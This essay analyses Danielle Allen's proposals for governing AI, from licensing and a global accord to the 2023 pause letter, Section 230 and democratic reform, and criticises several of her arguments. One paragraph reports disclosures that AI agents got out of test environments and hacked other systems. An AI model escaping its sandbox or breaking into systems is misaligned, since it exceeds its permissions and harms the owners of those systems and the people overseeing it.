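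The Roadmap also argues that national rules will be unstable without a global accord. Members would commit to no first use of generative foundation models against digital infrastructure or civilians, and to no unregulated release of models to open source. It suggests modeling the accord on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international policy on money laundering. Compliance would be hard to verify, because nobody can count the copies of a model the way nuclear inspectors measure uranium, and states often hide their part in cyberattacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that countries already disagreed about how to regulate AI at home and expected those disagreements to spread into global governance. The pledge on open release would now be especially hard to agree on, because it would most restrict China, whose companies publish the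 best open-weight models.

"A Roadmap for Governing AI" suggests that companies try experiments such as putting members of the public on their boards and holding citizens' assemblies regularly. Allen and her co-authors had just watched the upheaval on OpenAI's nonprofit board, and doubted that a lab could easily serve both a public mission and investors seeking profit.

### Is the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics organizational?

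Researchers in AI safety worry mostly about future catastrophe, while those in AI ethics study existing harms, such as biased policing software. Each group tends to see the other as a distraction. Allen and colleagues call the choice between these concerns a false one. They see the dispute as an organizational problem that a government can solve by assigning present harms to existing agencies and emerging capabilities to a new agency or task force. They propose this despite their low opinion of some people on the safety side, who they think have "taken cues from science fiction".

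Separate offices for different AI risks make sense. A country can set up one office for road safety and another for nuclear reactors without first settling whether car crashes matter more than nuclear accidents. Some of the dispute over AI is also about which risks matter more, and separate offices would help to calm it.

But a legislature still has to fund both offices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that short-term policy should focus mainly on frontier AI, the most advanced systems, partly because so few firms build it that the government can regulate them without a huge increase in capacity. A lawyer for people who lost welfare benefits because of a faulty algorithm would set a different priority. Skilled staff may be even scarcer than money, and an engineer testing a new model for the Department of Energy can't audit hiring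 software at the same time.

Separate agencies would also leave licensing officials with the deepest disagreement, which is over how likely a catastrophe is. Two officials could read the same law and test results and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a new model is expected to bring $1 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million expects a loss of $10 million and approves the model. A colleague who puts it at one in a thousand expects a loss of $10 billion and refuses.

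Actual proposals differ about as much. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a safety board that can set licensing thresholds and order shutdowns, and a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants policymakers to regulate conduct and, by default, leave models unregulated. Supporters of either view could run the agency in the Roadmap, with very different results.

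In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, Coeckelbergh (2025) criticizes a tendency to deny that AI governance is political and to take a technocratic shortcut. Calling the safety dispute organizational comes close to this. Allen's theory offers a better answer by holding that the public should decide how much risk to accept and have enough control over the regulator to ensure it follows that decision. But voters would then have to weigh a small chance of disaster against the certainty of harm today, so the dispute is still partly philosophical.

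### Licenses, incumbents and open models

Economists have long suspected that licenses protect the companies that hold them. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) recounts George Stigler's classic version of the argument. A few large firms have a lot at stake in any rule, while each member of the public has only a little, so the firms work harder to influence it and regulation ends up serving them. This can happen without bribery, because regulators depend on the industry for expertise and people move between jobs in government and industry.

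A license could also be harder for a new lab to afford than for a large company. If it required $20 million a year in testing and legal work, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, while a new lab might spend all the money it had. *Society-oriented AI governance* adds that centralized regulation of AI is slow and creates bottlenecks, and recommends spreading authority among several groups.

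In partial reply, Allen and colleagues propose sparing low-risk products the heavier rules and support antimonopoly measures to keep markets competitive. This protects a small company that builds an app but does much less for a small lab that wants to compete at the frontier, where competition is weakest. Public computing power could help such a lab, but Allen and colleagues want it mainly for government testing. Alex Pascal, a fellow at the Allen Lab, and the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman go further and propose public alternatives to corporate AI along with regulation like that of public utilities, according to the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page.

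The risk of regulatory capture should be compared with how labs operate without licenses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the voluntary commitments of frontier labs and finds that the labs define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, while the people affected cannot contest a decision to deploy. By Allen's standard this is domination, however careful the labs are. A captured regulator would still be a bad outcome, but voters can replace the politicians who oversee it, whereas they can't replace a lab's management. However, the roadmap doesn't explain how an ordinary person could challenge a license once the regulator had granted it.

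Limits on open release could concentrate power more directly. If only licensed companies can offer powerful models, everyone else depends on those companies, which is close to the centralization that Allen and her co-authors attacked in *How AI Fails Us*. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) acknowledges this concern but warns against exaggerating what wider access would achieve, since patients can benefit from a drug that AI helped discover without being able to run the model themselves. It also objects to calling the spread of tools "democratisation", because democracy is a way for groups to make decisions.

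That objection fits Allen's theory well, because having a copy of a model does not give anyone a say in the rules. But a copy does give universities, small firms and poorer countries some independence, because no company can take it back. The accord leaves room for this by ruling out only *unregulated* release, and the authors suggest that their certification scheme could help with tools built on open models. They do not define a regulated release, however. Requiring permission for every release would shift a lot of power to the large companies, while blocking only models that could help someone make a biological weapon would shift little.

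### What happened to the plan's foundations

The roadmap relied heavily on Biden's executive order for the registration of companies with the Department of Commerce, testing tools from the Department of Energy and a White House council to coordinate the agencies. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. One president can cancel another's order, and a full licensing system would probably have needed substantial new legislation anyway, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* explains. On a Harvard Kennedy School podcast after Trump returned to office, Allen still called on the federal government to license the leading AI firms like other high-risk national labs and to require continuing reports on what they discover.

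Europe has moved closer to the roadmap's proposals for powerful models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

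Rules on present harms have had a more mixed history. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus added apps that make fake nude images of people to the Act's list of forbidden uses. But it also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and public benefits, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Late technical standards were among the causes of the delay, so it doesn't prove that worries about powerful models displaced worries about bias. Still, the two concerns have not received equal treatment, even though the same law covers both.

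On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the case for licensing is stronger, because the license Allen and her co-authors propose would apply to a lab's research before it had a product to sell.

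## Allen's public positions on pausing and regulating AI, 2023 to 2026

Allen was an early signatory of the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a trade-press reprint, lists her alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. This was a blunter measure than the licenses for AI laboratories that Allen and her co-authors proposed ten months later.

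The letter's most dramatic passage asks whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, but Allen's own reasons concerned more immediate risks. In a television interview that month, GBH's *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development of artificial intelligence* (2023), she said that AI could impersonate anyone with a digital footprint and that a world already "drowning in misinformation" was about to get worse. She also expected layoffs in the tech sector.

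She gave a fuller account in an April column for the Washington Post, *The next level of AI is approaching. Our democracy isn't ready* (2023). She wrote that a healthy democracy could govern the new tools and put them to good use, but she doubted that American democracy was healthy enough. She argued that a pause would give it time to regulate AI and to try using some of the tools to improve government. She objected to letting a few engineers at a few labs set the direction for everyone. The Post newsletter *The week in ideas* (2023) quoted her call for "a breather for some collective learning".

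In the column, Allen also made proposals that didn't depend on a pause. She wanted faster work on technical standards and public money for outside auditors who could find out what a model can do and what data it takes in. She also suggested "compute governance", which she described as regulating the huge amounts of energy needed for the computing behind new models. The term more often refers to controls on chips and data centers, but the idea is similar, since a government can find a large computing site more easily than it can inspect an algorithm.

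Six months would have been too short for much of this. A pause starting in late March 2023 would have ended in September, before President Biden issued his executive order on AI and about four months before Allen and her colleagues released their own plan. The leading companies ignored the request anyway, as Otto, editor of the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, later noted.

Allen still thought the letter had worked. She told an audience at Rutgers University that it had caught policymakers' attention and pushed them to start regulating, according to The Daily Targum's *What is at stake with AI?* (2023). The letter probably did help draw their attention, but it is hard to credit it with any particular rule, because the European Union had proposed its AI Act two years earlier and ChatGPT's popularity would have brought AI to politicians' attention anyway.

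### Would a pause have helped autocracies?

Two months after the Rutgers talk, Allen and Weyl warned in their essay on generative AI that slowing the technology might let authoritarian states take the lead. That sounds like an argument against the letter she had signed.

The two positions are compatible if every country with a serious AI program joins the pause, because then no rival gains. Allen told GBH that governments should hold a global convention and establish a pause, which seems to be the closest she has come to explaining how she would avoid the danger. Neither her proposal nor the letter addresses the difficult case, in which American labs are willing to stop and Chinese labs are not.

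The risk of pausing alone depends on the size of the lead, which Raschka estimates is now only about three months. If American labs stopped for six months and the leading Chinese lab kept up its pace, the Chinese lab would end up about three months ahead. It might slow down, since some of a follower's progress comes from studying the leader. Even so, a pause by one country would now be very risky, and Allen's two statements are consistent only if she meant a pause that other countries would join and could verify.

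### The Washington Post columns

The 2023 column built on an argument Allen made in the Post on August 15, 2022, in *How social media has undermined our constitutional architecture*. James Madison, defending the new Constitution in the *Federalist Papers*, expected elected representatives to filter and moderate public opinion. He also expected that people with extreme views would have trouble finding one another in such a large country, so they would have to go through representatives to be heard. Allen argued that Facebook removed this second protection by letting factions organize across any distance, and that representation no longer works as designed.

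Allen called Facebook "the cause" of a crisis of representation. That overstates its role, because newspapers, the telegraph and radio had been making distance matter less for well over a century, although none of them made it as easy for scattered strangers to find each other. In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, she later listed technology as one cause of an illiberal age, together with economic inequality, migration, and policymakers' failure to keep ordinary people involved in decisions.

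In 2022, Allen's proposed remedies were a larger House of Representatives, districts that elect several members, ranked-choice voting, and investment in local programs where people solve problems together. None of them regulated Facebook. She was already answering a technological problem with electoral reform four years before she told an interviewer that democratic reform had to come first.

The AI column was part of a series on democratic reform that Allen began in January 2023 with *America is in a ‘Great Pulling Apart’. Can we pull together?* The Post turned the series into a ten-week email course in May 2024 (Franklin Matters, *Sign up for the Democracy, Refreshed, newsletter from Post Opinions*, 2024).

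Her column ended on October 25, 2024. Jeff Bezos, the paper's owner, had decided that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates, and Allen resigned the same day she wrote to her editors about it. In her resignation letter (2024) she called the decision a "shameful capitulation to misinformation" and said that readers make up their own minds better when they have good arguments in front of them. She went on to found The Renovator, a newsletter, and to write for The Atlantic, according to a former colleague's list, *Looking for Your Favorite Ex-Post Columnist?*

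### DOGE and three visions of technology

In 2025 Allen spoke at a conference in Paris about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration project that was cutting federal agencies and staff and was at first led by Musk. According to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she saw DOGE as an extreme political vision put into practice, and set out three ways of thinking about technology and power.

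Allen called the vision behind DOGE neoreaction, or extreme corporate libertarianism. Its supporters divide people into the talented and the untalented, measure talent by success in technology and business, and think the talented should hold power without the usual checks. They would replace nation-states with states run like corporations. On this view, it makes sense to dismantle the agencies meant to restrain such people and use AI instead.

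Allen called another vision "effective altruism or synthetic technocracy". In it, the tech elite still accumulates wealth and companies still control the technology, but the state protects those who lose out, for example with a universal basic income. She objected that people need political and economic power as well as a safety net. Her alternative was plurality, which she thought could also make government more responsive.

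This is a poor description of effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. They have mostly funded causes such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the prevention of pandemics and AI disasters. A universal basic income is not central to the movement. Technology executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI have backed it more prominently, and "synthetic technocracy" fits their outlook much better.

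Many effective altruists also want governments to restrain AI companies. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a large donor to work on AI risk, signed the pause letter, as did Allen. The letter said that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

Allen has a fair complaint about effective altruism, though. Effective altruists usually compare projects by how much they improve or save lives, and a share in governing is hard to fit into that comparison. The movement has also relied heavily on a few technology fortunes. Her complaint is close to her disagreement with Rawls over political liberty. She could have made it without saying that the movement favors corporate control. Her three visions are also compatible, since a country could pay everyone a basic income and give them more say over technology.

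Allen was milder about DOGE on the Harvard Kennedy School podcast. She agreed that government needed modernizing but worried about the lack of checks on the people using AI to access data across the federal government. She wanted governors to set up state offices that would use AI to make government more open and accountable. She also supported the "people's bid" for TikTok, a plan by technologists and policymakers to buy the app and redesign it to encourage better public discussion. An investor group that included Oracle acquired TikTok's American business instead.

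### Platform algorithms, antitrust and a bill of rights

Allen gave her most detailed recent statement in a 2026 interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies. She had moved somewhat from her 2022 column and now wanted to regulate platforms directly by changing Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects internet companies from liability for most of what their users post.

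In January 2025, Allen proposed replacing Section 230 with rules for algorithms in *Fracking the Forum*, written with the historian D. Graham Burnett and Peter Schmidt of the Strother School of Radical Attention. They thought the main problem was how platforms choose which posts to promote, more than the posts themselves. They argued that a company makes an editorial decision when it pushes an enraging post to millions of people, and should answer for that decision as a publisher would. Allen told Gultasli that the existing law wrongly treats speech and algorithms as the same thing.

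The comparison with publishers helps her case less than it seems to. A newspaper can lose a libel suit, but it can legally print a great deal of misleading political material, and so could a platform with the same duties. American courts also protect editorial choices as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of posts as expression, although it left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Calling an algorithm an editor could therefore make it harder to regulate. The proposal also applies more to social media than to generative AI, because Section 230 covers what other people write, and a chatbot writes its own text.

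Allen compared the present with the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age, when industrial monopolies sought control of politics as well as the economy. Governments broke up some of those companies in the early twentieth century, and she wants "another era of trust-busting". She welcomed Europe's efforts to build up its own technology companies as a challenge to the American ones. She also compared today's largest firms to the East India Company, which Britain allowed to grow until it was beyond control. Her modern example was Musk. By her account, his satellites make up about half of those in orbit and let him intervene in relations between states. She expects a hard struggle but thinks nation-states can win it, partly because people still live in particular places and care about them.

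Antitrust law could stop a company that owns computing centers from shutting out rival AI developers. It would do less about a frontier lab that is powerful despite having several strong competitors. Breaking up companies could also produce more labs racing one another, which the letter Allen signed in 2023 warned against. She would need the licensing system from the Roadmap, or something like it, to restrain the new competitors.

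Allen also called for "a formally articulated bill of rights against the powers of AI". She thinks existing rights, such as free association and protection from warrantless searches, already apply to AI, but that legal scholars need to spell out what those rights require when surveillance is so cheap. Suppose the police want to know who attended a protest. They would normally need a warrant to search everyone's phones, but they might be able to buy location records from a data broker and have an AI system match them to names. A clear rule could require a warrant for that too.

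The American Bill of Rights, however, restrains governments and mostly does not apply to private companies. Allen's other model, the EU's data protection law, also binds companies, so it is a better guide to what she wants. She also pointed to authors' lawsuits against Anthropic and others as a sign that existing rights can do more. The best-known suit only partly supports her point. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, but the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use.

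### Must democratic reform come first?

Allen told Gultasli that Europe had regulated technology companies better than the United States had, and concluded that the American failure was political. She therefore argued that the United States should first curb money in politics and restore voting rights, which would give the people the power to regulate the companies.

The revocation of Biden's executive order supports her, since rules last longer when the public has enough power to defend them.

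But governments have often regulated powerful companies before fixing their own democracies, including in the period Allen takes as her model. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. Americans did not elect their senators directly until after 1913, and women had no national right to vote until 1920. In her 2025 agenda for the lab, Allen praised a more recent example, the Digital Choice Act, which Utah passed under its existing political system. The law gives people ownership of their data and requires platforms to let them move it elsewhere and to work with competing services. Users can then leave a platform without losing touch with friends, which gives them some bargaining power.

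Circularity is also a problem. If a small, wealthy minority has captured American institutions, it can block limits on campaign money at least as easily as it can block an AI law, and it has more reason to.

Allen has tested the strategy herself. In 2026 she led a coalition that wanted nonpartisan primaries in Massachusetts, where candidates of all parties would compete in a single primary (Democracy Works, *The Declaration of Independence and democracy renovation*, 2026). The leaders of both main parties, labor unions and progressive groups opposed the measure (Lisinski, *Odd bedfellows*, 2026). One progressive opponent agreed that the current system was bad but thought the alternative was worse. Allen made a last appeal for a yes vote in The Harvard Crimson on election day (listed on the newspaper's *Danielle Allen* page), but voters rejected the measure. They did approve Election Day voter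 registration (Smith, *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*, 2026).

The state constitution bars substantially the same question from the next two state elections, so supporters can't put it back on the ballot by petition until 2032. That is a long time in AI, given that GPT-4 was the most powerful model anyone could use when Allen signed the pause letter less than four years ago.

On the same day, voters elsewhere acted on AI without waiting for new election rules. More than 30 localities in nine states voted for moratoriums, bans or other restrictions on data centers, according to a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*. This shows that the public can still push back against the industry, but only over things a town controls, such as whether a data center is built there. Controlling what a company trains elsewhere requires a working national government.

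Allen's order of priorities makes most sense as a ranking of importance, since she asks for licenses, antitrust action and new liability rules without waiting for democratic reform. If it were a timetable, it would conflict with her own worry about speed. She told Gultasli that the rapid and "totalizing" nature of the change concerned her more than anything else about AI. In 2023 her answer to that concern was to slow the technology down while democracy caught up, but she did not repeat it in the interview.

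The Future of Life Institute followed its first letter with a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In March 2026 it published a declaration against replacing people with AI and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Both are close to Allen's concerns, and her theory could readily defend the demand for public support, but she does not appear to have commented on either or on the later calls in 2026 to slow AI down.
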